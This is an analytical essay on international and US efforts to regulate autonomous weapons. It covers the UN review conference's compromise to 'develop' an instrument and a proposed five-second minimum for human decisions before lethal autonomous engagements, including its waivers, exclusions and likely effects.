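The review conference in November had to decide what to do with these elements. Before it met, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed starting negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules at the conference, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Majority support was not enough because the convention decides by consensus.

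Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the conference compromised and agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group now has two years to develop it and can recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately.

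Supporters of a treaty argue that waiting will make agreement harder. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups urge governments to act before these weapons become entrenched in military practice. The groups also fear that nobody will be accountable for unlawful killings. Panama argued in the expert group that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible.

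Opponents' positions differ. Russia sees no need for new restrictions. According to Reuters, Russia and the United States prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. Türkiye has long opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument, though it accepted the elements as a description of where governments agree. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

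Each side may drop human review because it suspects the other might. A treaty could ease that suspicion, but inspectors would find it hard to check a software setting. Countries could agree to keep tamper-resistant records of settings and engagements, although they would probably hesitate to show a rival how their defenses work. A ban on weapons that target people might be somewhat easier to monitor, because investigators could look for evidence of such attacks afterwards.

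Delay is also a problem because once a military has trained its forces around a weapon, it has more to lose from a rule against it. The mandate runs to 2028, and the Pentagon wants to buy large numbers of drones before then. But a treaty that the main military powers refused to join might change little about the weapons they use.

### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. The group bases the figure partly on the driving experiment by Lu and colleagues.

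Operational commanders could waive the requirement if a mission made it necessary, but Congress would have to be notified. ARI compares this to the notice Congress already gets about cyber operations and covert action. The proposal also excludes time-critical defensive systems that could not work with any delay.

ARI's argument suggests that 5 seconds may be too short. ARI claims that in engagements of 10 seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless, because operators cannot process a recommendation and override it in time. If so, giving an operator exactly 5 seconds would satisfy the law without giving them real control. ARI calls the figure a conservative minimum and "not a guarantee of meaningful oversight", and says operators also need training and clear displays.

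Congress would also have to decide what happens when the 5 seconds end. The weapon could fire unless someone objects, or it could require approval. Requiring approval stops more wrong attacks but also blocks some correct ones. ARI wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default, which implies approval. The law would need to set the time per target, since an operator who sees ten targets for 5 seconds has half a second for each.

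The exclusion removes most of the cases in which seconds are scarcest. The table applies the proposal to examples from earlier sections.

| Case | Time to decide | Likely effect of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Grenade fired at a tank from 100 m | Under half a second | None, because of the exclusion |
| Missile at 850 m/s | 9.5 seconds | Little or none if the exclusion applies |
| Missile at 280 m/s | 64 seconds | Depends on how Congress defines "time-critical" |
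| Jammed drone that selects its own target | Over a minute, but no link to a person | Forbidden without a waiver |
| Building on a target list | Often hours | None if a person already approves each strike |

The biggest change would be for jammed drones. Whether the operator has 5 seconds or 5 minutes to decide makes no difference if the drone cannot receive the answer. A commander would need a waiver before sending such a drone to find its own target, and Congress would learn how often that happened. A drone that only follows a truck its pilot has chosen might not need a waiver, since a person has made the decision. ARI considers jamming the strongest operational case for autonomy, so commanders in a war like Ukraine's might ask for waivers constantly.

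The proposal could make the review of target lists look better than it is. A person reviewing 1,000 buildings would need about 83 minutes at 5 seconds each, or 500 hours at half an hour each. If officials treated 5 seconds as the legal standard for adequate review, the proposal could encourage them to check less.

The proposal would also have done little to prevent the best-known mistakes, since the crews whose timing is well documented had a minute or more to decide. Requiring approval might have saved the American F/A-18 that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. But the battery was defending against what looked like a ballistic missile, and the proposal would probably exclude systems used for that purpose.

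The proposal would mainly change who has to justify the choice. At present, an American commander may use an approved autonomous weapon without giving Congress a reason for leaving a person out of each decision. Under ARI's plan, a commander would need an exclusion or a waiver to do without human approval. That could discourage unnecessary automation if Congress kept the exclusion narrow, for example by exempting a ship's defense only against missiles faster than a set speed, so that the crew still had to judge slower ones.

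ARI's second proposal may be more useful for the excluded weapons. It would require contractors to prove that an AI system is reliable before winning a contract, and to supply a document listing its training data, known failures and the situations where it should not be used. A captain who must set limits hours before an attack could use that document to judge which objects the system can reliably tell apart, and leave the rest to the crew.
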